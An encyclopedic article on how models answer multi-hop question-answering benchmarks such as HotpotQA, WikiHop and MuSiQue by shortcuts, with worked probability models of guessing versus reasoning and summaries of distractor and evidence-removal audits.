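# Shortcut guessing in multi-hop question-answering benchmarks, and how distractor facts and longer reasoning chains reduce it

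## Multi-hop questions and the ways to answer them without reasoning

Multi-hop question answering is a natural language processing task in which a system receives a question and a collection of texts, and must combine facts from two or more of the texts to find the answer. Researchers use benchmarks, which are large sets of questions with known answers, to measure how well a system reasons over what it reads. A high score is evidence of reasoning only if the questions can't be answered in an easier way, and on the best-known benchmarks they often can.

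Most of these benchmarks are extractive, meaning the answer is a span of words in the supplied text that the system has to pick out. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) set the pattern with *SQuAD*, which has more than 100,000 questions, each about a single Wikipedia passage. Multi-hop benchmarks keep the format but spread the facts over several passages. For example, one question in HotpotQA (2018) asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat is protected by the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, a Congolese reserve. One paragraph states that the reserve protects the habitat of bonobos, and another gives the bonobo's former name, "pygmy chimpanzee".

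Each step that uses one of these facts is a hop, and the hops, in order, form the reasoning chain. Each hop corresponds to a sub-question that could stand alone. Here, the sub-questions are "Which animal does the reserve protect?" and "What did people once call the bonobo?" The bonobo is the bridge entity because it answers the first sub-question and is needed to ask the second. The two paragraphs that contain the facts are the gold paragraphs, and any others supplied with the question are distractors.

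Questions of this kind are called bridge questions. The other common kind is the comparison question, such as "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" Here neither hop depends on the other, so the system looks up the two rock bands separately and compares what it finds.

Two scores are standard. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the system's answer is identical to the reference answer, ignoring case, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives credit for shared words. If the reference is "pygmy chimpanzee" and the system returns "chimpanzee", EM is 0. For F1, the one word returned is correct (precision P = 1) and covers half of the reference (recall R = 1/2), so F1 = 2PR/(P + R) = 0.67. That seems fair for an answer with slightly wrong boundaries, but F1 also gives partial credit to some wrong answers. For example, "common chimpanzee", a different species that the same paragraph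 mentions, scores 0.5. Benchmarks report the average over all questions, usually as a percentage, and the two averages can differ widely. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) reports 66.3 EM and 81.5 F1 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on HotpotQA.

Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) note in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* that a hop may lead from one document to another in one dataset and between sections of the same document in another. Their formal definition requires a set of more than one text that together entail the answer. A question can meet this definition and still need only one hop, because if a single paragraph entails the answer, that paragraph plus any other does too. Benchmark builders have found it hard to meet the stricter requirement that a question cannot be answered with less than the whole chain.

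### The making of HotpotQA

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HOTPOTQA*, began with the links in Wikipedia. If the first paragraph of article A links to article B, the subject of B can usually serve as a bridge entity between them. Many articles link to a country but have little else in common with it, so the team restricted bridge entities to pages from hand-picked categories. Three times out of four, the procedure drew a linked pair of paragraphs and showed it to a crowd worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who wrote a question that was supposed to need both. Otherwise it drew two entities from one of 42 lists of similar things, and the worker wrote a question comparing them. Workers also marked the sentences that supported the answer. The team collected 112,779 questions.

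The team then moved 18,089 mostly single-hop questions into the training data, after finding that certain prolific workers tended to write questions of that kind. It also moved the 56,814 questions that a 2018 model answered correctly and with high confidence, which made up 60% of the remainder. The team drew the development set and the test sets, of 7,405 questions each, from the hard questions that were left. Removing the questions that a 2018 model found easy doesn't ensure that the rest resist shortcuts, since a later model may well find an easy way to answer them.

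Yang and colleagues added the distractors last. They used each question as a query to retrieve eight Wikipedia paragraphs by TF-IDF, a method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. They counted the words in adjacent pairs. They then shuffled the eight paragraphs with the two gold paragraphs to make the ten-paragraph version of the task, which they call the distractor setting.

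The people who wrote the questions never saw the distractors, so nothing guarantees that a reader with all ten paragraphs needs both gold ones, as Jiang and Bansal (2019) point out in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*. They describe two ways the design can fail. First, a single distractor might contain all the evidence, though they found no such case, since a Wikipedia article on one subject rarely goes into the details of another. Second, the eight distractors might contain nothing that competes with the answer, and they often found this problem.

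HotpotQA also has an open setting, called "full wiki". The system gets the question and the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million, with no hint of which two matter, so in practice it must search before it reads. The baseline model of Yang and colleagues used TF-IDF to select ten paragraphs, then read those. Its test score fell from 59.0 F1 in the distractor setting to 34.4. Most of the loss seems to come from failed searches. On the development set, the model's F1 dropped from 59.1 to 30.4 on bridge questions, but only from 55.1 to 50.7 on comparison questions, which usually name both of the articles needed. A low score in the open setting is therefore weak evidence that the questions require reasoning, because a system that never finds the right paragraph fails whether or not they do.

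*Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017) introduced WikiHop, a dataset built from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Each item is a query, such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?), with a set of linked articles. The system chooses from a list of candidate answers, which for this query includes India, Iran, Pakistan and Somalia.

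In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated the 192,606 questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA by filling templates with Wikidata facts and Wikipedia text. The dataset's distractors also come from TF-IDF retrieval, but the team used the entity types of the gold paragraphs to choose among the 50 best matches.

In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) joined single-hop questions from older datasets into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. They kept only combinations in which the later question was hard to answer without the earlier answer. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) still tests models on MuSiQue's 2,417 answerable development questions.

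### Skipping the first hop

The bonobo question comes from *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019), which prints all ten paragraphs supplied with the question. The two gold paragraphs cover the Lomako reserve and the bonobo. The eight distractors cover a nature reserve in northern France, a French commune with fossil beds, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, a national park in Guadeloupe, a reserve on a Guadeloupean island, a reserve on Saint Barthélemy, and two small islands nearby.

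All eight distractor paragraphs are about places. They mention goats and tortoises in passing, but only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, and it also contains the words "formerly called". A reader looking for an animal's former name can therefore copy "pygmy chimpanzee" from that paragraph and skip the first hop, which is to find out what the Lomako reserve is for.

The question doesn't mention bonobos, because the reader has to identify the bonobo in the first hop. It does contain "Réserve Naturelle", so a search for texts that share its words returns nature reserves. The distractors therefore offer alternatives to the right reserve in the first hop, but no alternative answers in the second. Word-based retrieval can cause this problem for any bridge question, because such a question describes its bridge entity without naming it.

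Min and colleagues conclude that whether a question requires multi-hop reasoning depends on both the question and the supplied evidence. This question is compositional, and "the former name of the animal" would not identify a single answer across all of Wikipedia, where many animals have had other names, so the shortcut depends on which paragraphs are supplied. If one of the paragraphs about an island were replaced with one about a different animal that once had another name, the reader would have to find out which animal the reserve protects.

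### Shortcuts that a distractor can block

A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without carrying out all the hops. In *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022) describe shortcuts as correlations in the data that let a model score well without acquiring the knowledge the task was meant to require. Many shortcuts rely on a cue that happens to fit only one span in the text. A distractor can block such a shortcut by adding a wrong span that fits the same cue.

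A reader can answer the bonobo question by matching the answer type, which means working out what kind of thing the answer must be and choosing the only one in the text. Yun and colleagues give a recent example with a large language model. They asked it "In which county is Mark Dismore's birthplace located?" and gave it a paragraph stating that the city of Greenfield is the seat of Hancock County, Indiana. The model correctly answered "Hancock County", but when the researchers asked it where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable. It had chosen Hancock County because the question asked for a county. If a second paragraph described a town in another county, the model would have two candidates and would need the birthplace to tell which was correct.

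Even when several spans have the right type, the wording of the question may reveal the answer. Jiang and Bansal discuss a HotpotQA question about what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. The intended first hop is to find that the father is Peter Schmeichel. A reader can skip it by looking for a sentence with "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", which leads directly to "World's Best Goalkeeper". Word matching also works on an example from *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019), a question about the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The sentence with the answer repeats "hotel company" and "head office" almost word for word. If there were also a paragraph about another hotel company with its head office in a different city, matching these words would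 no longer be enough to identify the answer.

A closely related fault comes from the question itself, when its last sub-question is so specific that a reader can answer it without the earlier ones. Trivedi and colleagues take a HotpotQA question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*, Kurt Vonnegut. Without Vonnegut's name, the last sub-question still describes someone best known for a satirical novel, and the supplied text mentions only one such person. They contrast this with a question that asks only for the novel an author was best known for. Its text mentions three such novels, so the reader needs to know who the author is.

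Adding a distractor about a second satirist would fix the Vonnegut question, but this doesn't work for every question. The more detailed the last sub-question is, the fewer real things fit it. If only one fits, no truthful distractor can supply a second candidate, so the builder has to reword the question or invent a fact.

### Shortcuts that no distractor can block

Some questions contain conditions that are not needed to find the answer. Min and colleagues cite one that asks for the founder of the corporation Kaiser Ventures and adds that the founder was an American industrialist who became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. Because the company had only one founder, a reader can ignore everything after its name, and no factually accurate distractor can change that. A made-up paragraph naming a second founder would contradict the gold paragraph and leave the question with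 two defensible answers.

Certain comparison questions have the same defect. "Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers?" can be answered from either writer's paragraph alone. A reader who learns that Roth was not English, for example, can infer that the answer is Childers. Yang and colleagues had already noted that the article on Iron Maiden is enough to answer whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is from the UK. They added yes/no questions, such as whether the two bands come from the same country, so that readers would have to check both articles.

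When a benchmark lists candidate answers, a system may be able to choose among them without reading the text. Chen and Durrett show a WikiHop query about the employer of a person called Navarro, in which the National Autonomous University of Mexico is the only candidate that could be an employer. Adding paragraphs does not prevent this shortcut, because the system reads none of them, so plausible alternatives have to be added to the candidate list. Welbl and colleagues tried to guard against type matching by drawing wrong candidates from the answers to other queries about the same relation, but the Navarro query shows that some lists still had only one candidate of the right type. Extractive benchmarks avoid this form of the problem because the system must consider every span in the text.

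A system can also recall the answer from its training. Yun and colleagues report that a language model given no text correctly answered "Who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*?" with "Mike Medavoy". *Hi-Q* (2026) makes one comparison of this kind on MuSiQue, in which the more capable model did better from the questions alone: GPT-4o-mini reached 13.1 EM and GPT-5 reached 25.0. The model may carry out both hops from memory in such cases, which would be a kind of reasoning but would not involve reading a text. Distractors might confuse such a model, but they don't remove the knowledge that lets it answer without the text.

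The last shortcut is overlap between a benchmark's training and test data. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found pairs such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" in a test set and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" in the matching training set. Their datasets contain ordinary factual questions that weren't designed to involve multiple hops. In a multi-hop dataset, the repeated part can be smaller and harder to spot. Trivedi and colleagues count two multi-hop questions as overlapping if they share a sub-question, the answer to a sub-question, or a gold paragraph.

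A model may even carry over a mere statistical regularity from its training data. While building WikiHop, Welbl and colleagues noticed that whenever the supplied documents included the article on London, the answer was likely to be the United Kingdom, regardless of the query. A model trained on such data can learn this association and use it instead of reading the documents. Adding distractors does not prevent this, and the London article can supply the clue even when it is a distractor. The benchmark's builder has to reduce the number of examples that pair a document with the answer it predicts, or split the data so that training and test questions share as little as possible.

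## Why competing answers make guessing pay less, and when longer chains do

A shortcut does most harm when it scores higher than reasoning, because a model trained to score well tends to adopt whatever scores best. Trivedi and colleagues compare the two with a short calculation. Suppose a model performs a hop correctly with probability p when it has the results of the earlier hops, and with probability r when it doesn't. Losing information shouldn't help, so r is at most p. If success on one hop is independent of success on the others, a model that works through all k hops reaches the right answer with probability at most p^k, and may do worse because it also has to work out what the hops are. A model that goes straight to the last hop succeeds with probability r, however large k is.

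Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability p = 0.9 and guesses the final answer correctly with probability r = 0.70. Full reasoning then succeeds with probability 0.81 on two-hop questions, 0.73 on three-hop questions and 0.66 on four-hop questions, so guessing is less accurate than reasoning at two and three hops but more accurate at four. Extra hops lower the accuracy of reasoning but not of guessing, so on their own they make guessing relatively more attractive. Trivedi and colleagues want questions for which r is far below p and also below p^k, the probability of getting all k hops right.

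The chain length at which guessing scores as well as reasoning depends heavily on p. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same power law to estimate how long a task a model can complete, and its formula gives the crossover here as k = ln r / ln p. With r = 0.70, that is 3.4 hops for p = 0.9 but 11.7 for p = 0.97. On a four-hop benchmark, guessing can therefore score higher than reasoning for a weaker model but not for a strong one.

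Extra hops make a shortcut less useful if each hop needs the result of the one before. Suppose a builder extends the question about Kurt Vonnegut's famous satirical novel by asking what year the novel came out. If the text gives publication years for several novels, a reader can't go straight to the year. It can still guess the novel and look up the year, which succeeds with probability 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63, but now it has to connect two facts. If the text gives only one year, the reader can jump to that, and the new hop doesn't make the shortcut less useful. Adding a hop at the start of the chain, such as replacing the title *Armageddon in Retrospect* with a clue to it, doesn't affect the guess. In general, a reader can start from the last hop it can manage without the earlier ones. If the third hop of a four-hop question stands alone, the reader only has to do the last two.

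### How often models succeed without the first hop

On HotpotQA, r seems to have exceeded p^k even at two hops for some of the best models of 2019. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer ...*, split each of 1,000 bridge questions into two sub-questions and had people check the results. They then tested three systems, DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA, on the whole questions and the sub-questions. The percentages below are calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers, scored by exact match.

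| | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sub-questions right | 28 | 34 | 30 |
| Both right, if the two were independent | 27 | 34 | 32 |
| Whole question right | 58 | 63 | 53 |
| Whole question right, among cases with the first sub-question wrong | 56 | 62 | 50 |

The first two rows nearly agree, so independence is a reasonable assumption for these systems. But the systems answered the whole question correctly far more often than they answered both of its parts correctly. One model correctly answered 1999 when asked what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. When asked which film that was, it named *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. The band's name was probably enough for it to get the year.

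The last row is a rough estimate of r, and it may be too high. The systems had trained on whole questions, so they may have failed sub-questions on their own that they could answer as part of the longer question. Exact match also rejects some acceptable answers. When Tang and colleagues repeated the count with a more lenient score, the share with both sub-questions right rose to between 41% and 51%, but the share of whole questions right also rose, to between 67% and 77%.

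### What competing answers do to a guess

Distractors can lower r. If the text contains only one span that fits the last sub-question, a guesser is certain to find it. One competing answer cuts the chance to 1/2, and a second cuts it to 1/3. Min and colleagues noted that a model might do well by guessing among two or three options of the right type, though they did not test this.

A simple formula shows how the number of distractors and their relevance contribute. It is an illustration made for this reference, not a published result. Let there be n distractors, each of which independently contains a competing answer with probability q, and let the model choose at random among all the answers that fit. If m distractors compete, the model is right with probability 1/(m + 1). Averaging over the possible values of m gives

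r = (1 − (1 − q)^(n+1)) / ((n + 1)q).

| Chance that a distractor competes (q) | Distractors (n) | Average number of competing answers | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 0.22 |

HotpotQA gives each question eight distractors, and MuSiQue gives each two-hop question 18. At q = 0.05, the guesser is still right about two-thirds of the time with 18 distractors. Keeping eight distractors but making each one ten times as likely to compete (q = 0.5) lowers the guesser's success rate, r, to 0.22. Reaching that rate with irrelevant distractors, at q = 0.05, would take about 90 of them.

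The low value of q is plausible. Jiang and Bansal examined 50 bridge questions from HotpotQA and found that a reader could skip the first hop in 26 of them, because no distractor competed with the answer. If all eight distractors fail to compete 52% of the time, then (1 − q)^8 = 0.52, which makes q about 0.08 and r about 0.74. This estimate is rough because the sample is small.

With p = 0.9, a guesser at r = 0.82 does slightly better than full reasoning on two-hop questions. At r = 0.66 the two do about equally well at four hops, and at r = 0.22 reasoning does better up to 14 hops. These comparisons slightly favor the guesser because they assume it never misreads the last hop. If it makes mistakes there as often as the reasoner does, each crossover comes one hop later.

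The guesser's success also depends on how evenly the competing answers are spread over the questions. Eighteen distractors at q = 0.05 give each question 0.9 competing answers on average, but 40% of the questions get none, and the guesser is always right on those. Giving every question exactly one competing answer results in r = 0.5, and raises the average only from 0.9 to 1.

Wrong options in multiple-choice exams often attract too few candidates to compete with the right answer. *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* covers 737 questions, each with four wrong options. About two-thirds of these options each attracted fewer than 5% of candidates, and only 21 questions had four wrong options that each attracted at least 5%. Easier questions had more of these rarely chosen options, so part of the reason is that many candidates knew the answer.

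A benchmark builder can also increase the number of competing answers with the length of the chain. Yun and colleagues give each question as many false chains as it has hops, and each false chain departs from the true one at a different hop. If all the chains end in different answers of the right type, a random choice among them is right 1/3 of the time on a two-hop question and 1/5 of the time on a four-hop question. Longer chains then make guessing less successful, but only because they add competing answers.

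### What these calculations leave out

Hops are not always independent. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) gives the general form, in which the probability of completing a chain is the product of the probabilities of getting each hop right given that the earlier ones were right. This can exceed p^k when p is an average over questions of unequal difficulty. If a model gets each hop right with probability 1 on half the questions and 0.8 on the other half, p is 0.9. Its expected score on four-hop questions is 0.70, the same as the guesser's in the first example, rather than the 0.66 that p^k gives.

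Errors can also make further errors more likely. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested language models on tasks that require tracking a changing state, such as the order of a list after a series of swaps. The models made an error on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and on 8.9% of steps that followed an error. Only the lower rate applies to a chain without mistakes, so p^k slightly underestimates success if p is averaged over all steps. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect when they planted wrong results in a model's record of a running sum, but the effect was mostly absent in models that reasoned at length before answering. Neither experiment used questions about texts, for which the size of the effect may differ.

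Some hops are harder than others, and a model that knows every fact in a chain can still fail to combine them. In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote four-hop questions with four answer options each and also tested each hop separately, with the answers to earlier hops filled in. Without written-out reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 86%, 87%, 85% and 66% on the four hops. The product is 42%, but the model answered 49% of the whole questions correctly. Guessing could account for the difference, since a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time. But even when models got all four single hops right, their direct answers to the whole question were correct only about 60% of the time.

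The formula for r has a weakness too, because a model may not choose at random among answers of the right type. It can sometimes pick out one answer by matching words, as in the question about the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company. Paragraphs about a dozen other cities would add many answers of the right type, but a model that matches the words "head office" would ignore them all. A distractor competes only if it fits every cue the model can use, so a benchmark builder who counts every answer of the right type will overestimate q.

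Models may also learn to recognise distractors. Jiang and Bansal added paragraphs with randomly chosen titles, but were concerned that a model could learn to ignore them because their titles appeared nowhere else in the supplied text. For each title, they therefore added another paragraph that contained it. Trivedi and colleagues took MuSiQue's distractors from paragraphs that answer other single-hop questions, so that they would look like gold paragraphs. The formula suggests that these precautions matter. If a model learns to dismiss half of the competing paragraphs, q in effect falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and with eight distractors r rises from 0.22 to 0.41. If it learns to dismiss nine in ten, r returns to 0.82.

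### Difficulty and guessability

A dataset is difficult if models with access to the full input often fail on it. Its guessability is the highest score a model can reach without some of the input needed for the intended reasoning. In the calculations above, difficulty depends mainly on p^k and guessability on r. Obscure wording lowers p but may leave r almost unchanged, so it can make a dataset much harder without making it a better test of multi-hop reasoning.

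Exam designers use separate parameters for the two. In a standard model from item response theory, the probability that a person of ability θ answers a question correctly is

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question distinguishes between people of different ability. The parameter c is the score that people of very low ability get by guessing, about 0.25 for four equally plausible options. Raising b lowers the scores of people who can do the task but doesn't change c.

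In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of both kinds of change on 73 questions from MuSiQue. They first rewrote the true chain with invented names, so that models couldn't recall the answer, and split some facts into several statements. They then added false chains that lead to other answers. To test whether models relied on the intended evidence, they removed the evidence for one hop at a time from questions a model had answered correctly and counted how often the model then failed. The table gives averages in percent over three current models, including Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, and six earlier ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

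| Version of the questions | Accuracy, current models | Failures after removal of one hop's evidence, current models | Accuracy, earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9 | 23.3 | 65.5 |
| True chain rewritten | 93.0 | 57.9 | 58.8 |
| True chain rewritten, false chains added | 82.8 | 91.3 | 19.5 |

On the original questions, the current models kept more than three-quarters of their correct answers when evidence they supposedly needed was removed. Rewriting the chain lowered their accuracy by only two points but more than doubled their dependence on the evidence, so the questions became much less guessable but barely harder. The false chains increased this dependence by another 33 points and lowered accuracy by ten points.

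The same false chains lowered the earlier models' accuracy by 39 points. We can't tell from this drop how those models had been answering before, because a model can fail either when it loses a shortcut or when the added text confuses its reasoning. Tao and colleagues ran the removal test only on the current models because the earlier ones got too few of the hardened questions right to give a useful estimate.

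## Testing a dataset with models and readers that cannot do the full reasoning

A builder can measure how guessable a dataset is by withholding something the intended reasoning needs and counting how often a reader still answers correctly. This should be the first check on any multi-hop dataset. It takes little effort, and if a reader without half the evidence does nearly as well as one with all of it, high scores on the dataset are poor evidence of reasoning. The tests differ in what they withhold.

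| What the reader gets | What the reader lacks | What a high score proves |
|---|---|---|
| The question, with or without answer options | All the text | The options or the reader's memory give the answer away |
| Each sentence separately | Any link between sentences | One sentence fits the question well enough to locate the answer |
| Each paragraph separately | Any link between paragraphs | One paragraph is enough to pick out the answer |
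| The text and a few words of the question | Most of the question's conditions | The type of answer nearly identifies it |
| All the text except the evidence for one hop | One hop | The reader can skip that hop or fill it in from elsewhere |

A high score by a limited reader proves that a dataset has a problem. A low score doesn't rule out a problem, because a better reader might do more with the same input. Scores also include lucky guesses, so they have to be compared with chance.

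### Answering without the text

Welbl and colleagues tried several ways of choosing among WikiHop's candidate answers without reading the documents. On the test set, a random choice was right 11.5% of the time. Choosing the candidate that was most often correct for the same kind of query in the training data, such as queries about a country, was right 38.8% of the time. Another method, which used only associations between documents and answers, such as the one between the London article and the United Kingdom, scored 74.6% on an early version of the dataset. The team then discarded items with strong associations, which lowered the method's score to 36.7% but also cut the training set from about 528,000 items to 44,000.

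Human checks did not catch the problem. Crowd workers judged whether each answer followed from its documents and whether inferring it took more than one document. On a smaller test set of items that passed both checks, the guess based on past frequency did better, at 44.2%. The workers had judged how many documents are needed to establish the answer, but guessing it can take fewer.

The guess depends on recognising names. When Welbl and colleagues replaced every candidate with a placeholder that changed from item to item, the guess's score fell to 12.0%, about the level of chance. The change did not make the dataset harder. The better of their two reading models improved from 42.9% to 54.5%, partly because a one-word placeholder is easier to pick out than a long name.

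Chen and Durrett trained a model specifically to answer without the documents. It converted the query and each candidate into vectors and scored how well they matched. On WikiHop's development set, with the real names in place, it chose the correct candidate 59.7% of the time. Three published systems that did use the documents scored 56.0%, 62.8% and 64.8%, so the best of them was only about five points ahead.

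They also made a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA by adding nine entities, picked at random from the paragraphs, to each correct answer. The no-text model scored 68.0%, compared with 10% for chance. Randomly picked entities make weak wrong options, so this result reflects a flaw in the conversion more than in HotpotQA itself. Two models trained on the same options with the text available scored only 68.8% and 70.0%, while a model trained to pick spans from the text and then made to choose among the options scored 76.0%. The text was evidently useful, but the models trained on options had hardly learned to use it, which is a reason for caution about training on multiple-choice questions.

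With a large language model and no answer options, the same test mostly measures memory. In *Hi-Q*, GPT-4o-mini answered from the questions alone and got exact-match (EM) scores of 29.4 on HotpotQA and 23.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 13.1 on MuSiQue. Exact match can badly understate such results. *ReaRAG* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 10.0 EM on HotpotQA without text, but 35.0% on a more lenient measure of accuracy. On MuSiQue, it scored 2.0 EM and 11.0% on the lenient measure. The lenient score is therefore the better one for estimating how much a model remembers.

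Some dataset builders now use the no-text test as a filter. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, gave three language models 1,604 questions without the documents and told them to abstain if they were unsure. It flagged a question as guessable if at least two of the three answered it correctly. The same models can't then provide a fair estimate of how guessable the remaining questions are, because the filter kept questions that they mostly failed, so a fair estimate needs a model that wasn't used in the filtering. *RECON* acknowledges this limitation of its own figures.

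*NovelHopQA* (2025) ran the test on 800 of its questions about novels, giving models either no text or irrelevant text. Accuracy was low. Including irrelevant text is useful because a model may refuse to answer when it has nothing to read but guess when it has something.

A low no-text score shows only that a model needs some of the text. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) builds longer questions, mostly of three to five hops, from the material behind HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Its reader model answered 14.3% and 14.7% of them without passages, and the paper concludes that the benchmarks require retrieval, but a reader might still be able to skip most of the chain. The paper addresses this more directly by removing questions whose last gold passage appeared in the top ten results of a word-based search using only the question, since a system could reach that passage without the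 earlier hops.

A model can't answer questions about invented facts from memory, but it can still use the answer options to guess. For *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write news stories about fictional people and events, along with multi-hop questions about them. Given four options but no articles, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 53.6% of a sample of the multi-hop questions. On questions about the time between two events, it scored 24.4%, about chance. The team reviewed the questions it got right and found no obvious giveaway. They suspect the correct answers looked more probable to GPT-4 Turbo because a similar model wrote the options.

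### Reading one sentence or one paragraph at a time

Chen and Durrett gave a model the whole text but made it score each sentence against the question without using information from the other sentences. The model then chose the highest-scoring sentence, which counted as correct if it contained the answer. They built a simple version and a stronger one that compared the words of the question and the sentence more closely. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each version chose a correct sentence.

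| | WikiHop | HotpotQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | 6.5 | 5.4 | 22.1 |
| Simple model | 60.9 | 45.4 | 70.0 |
| Stronger model | 66.1 | 57.2 | 88.0 |

On both multi-hop datasets, the stronger model found the answer more than half the time without connecting any two sentences. On HotpotQA it scored 12 points higher than the simple model, so testing with only the simple model would have made the dataset look much less vulnerable to shortcuts than it was.

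Finding the sentence is easier than finding the answer, because a sentence may contain several names or dates that fit the question, and a reader may need another sentence to choose between them. Chen and Durrett accept that their test therefore overestimates what such a model could score on HotpotQA, though they think these cases are a minority. There is also an error in the other direction, because some of the stronger model's failures on HotpotQA must be ordinary mistakes on questions that one sentence could settle. Even on SQuAD, where one sentence is usually enough and there were far fewer sentences to choose from, that model failed 12% of the time.

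Min and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which the model had to produce the answer itself. They gave BERT, a language model from Google, the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, BERT picked the span most likely to be the answer and scored four possibilities: that the answer was a span, "yes", "no", or absent from the paragraph. After all ten paragraphs, the system selected the one with the lowest "absent" score and returned its span, "yes" or "no", whichever had scored highest.

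The system reads each paragraph separately and then compares only their scores, so it can't use the Lomako paragraph to find out that it should look for the bonobo. It can still learn to pick a paragraph about an animal with a former name.

A model that could not combine information from different paragraphs scored 67.1 F1 on HotpotQA's development set. The best systems on the public leaderboard in March 2019 scored just under 70 on the hidden test set, and several of them used designs meant for multi-hop reasoning. The two sets seem to be about equally hard, since one older model scored 58.3 on the development set and 59.0 on the test set. So at that time, the ability to combine paragraphs added at most about three points to the top leaderboard scores.

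Min and colleagues next cut each question to five words, starting from the question word. The bonobo question becomes "What is the former name", which mentions neither a reserve nor an animal. The model still scored 52.1 F1, more than three-quarters of its original score. For many questions, then, the model needs little more than the type of answer and the ten paragraphs, even though the removed conditions were meant to require a chain of reasoning.

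A limited model should also train on the version of the dataset being tested. When Min and colleagues swapped in new distractors, their model lost 20 points, but it recovered about two-thirds of them after retraining on similar distractors. The score before retraining would have greatly overstated how well the new distractors worked.

### People with a paragraph missing

To see whether people can take the same shortcuts, Min and colleagues gave graduate students in language processing 200 bridge questions from HotpotQA. One group saw all ten paragraphs, and the other saw all except the gold paragraph that did not contain the answer. The first group scored 87.4 F1 and the second 82.1. Most of the questions were clearly still answerable without the missing paragraph, though some of the five-point gap may be chance, since the groups were made up of different people and there were only 200 questions.

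They then sorted 100 bridge questions by what made a one-hop answer possible, taking the supplied paragraphs into account.

| What the question requires | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both hops | 27 | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology; the text mentions several universities |
| One hop, because the distractors are weak | 35 | The government post held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in a certain film; the text mentions only one actress with such a post |
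| One hop, because a condition is redundant | 26 | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, with a description of the founder added |
| One hop, because the question is simple | 8 | The release date of an album by the band Poison |

The remaining four questions had wrong or ambiguous reference answers. Better distractors could fix at most the 35 questions in the second row, which would raise the share that needs both hops from 27% to 62%. The 34 questions in the last two rows need only one hop no matter what else the text contains, so the builder has to rewrite or discard them.

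This breakdown doesn't fully explain the students' scores. It counts 69 of the 96 sound questions, or 72%, as needing only one hop, but the students who lacked a paragraph scored 94% as high as those who had everything. The samples may have differed, but it looks as though the students also correctly answered many of the questions counted as multi-hop, either by choosing between two or three plausible answers or by using general knowledge. A limited reader's score can therefore be well above the share of questions that need only one hop.

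Min and colleagues wrote rules to sort comparison questions by the operation they require. Questions that compare quantities, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, made up 45% and always need both paragraphs. Single-paragraph BERT scored 54.5 F1 on them. Another 36% need one or both paragraphs, depending on the facts. For example, a reader asked whether Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People are both magazines could answer no if Hot Rod were not one, but because it is, the reader must also check the other. The model scored 56.2 F1 on these questions. It scored 70.5 F1 on the 17% that ask which of two things fits a description, because either paragraph is enough to answer them.

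Most comparison questions have only two possible answers, so the first two scores are close to chance. The model averaged about 58 F1 over all the comparison questions that could be sorted. Its overall score was 67.1, so it must have scored higher than that on bridge questions. On this evidence, HotpotQA's comparison questions were harder to answer from a single paragraph than its bridge questions, even though bridge questions look more like multi-hop reasoning because each hop depends on the one before.

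### Language models with one hop's evidence removed

Recent audits repeat the missing-paragraph test with large language models. Tao and colleagues ran their version with three current models on samples of 300 to 790 questions from three existing benchmarks. As a control, they removed a similar amount of background text instead. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | All text | One hop's evidence removed | Background text removed |
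|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 69.7 | 81.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 74.5 | 89.1 |
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 65.4 | 87.3 |

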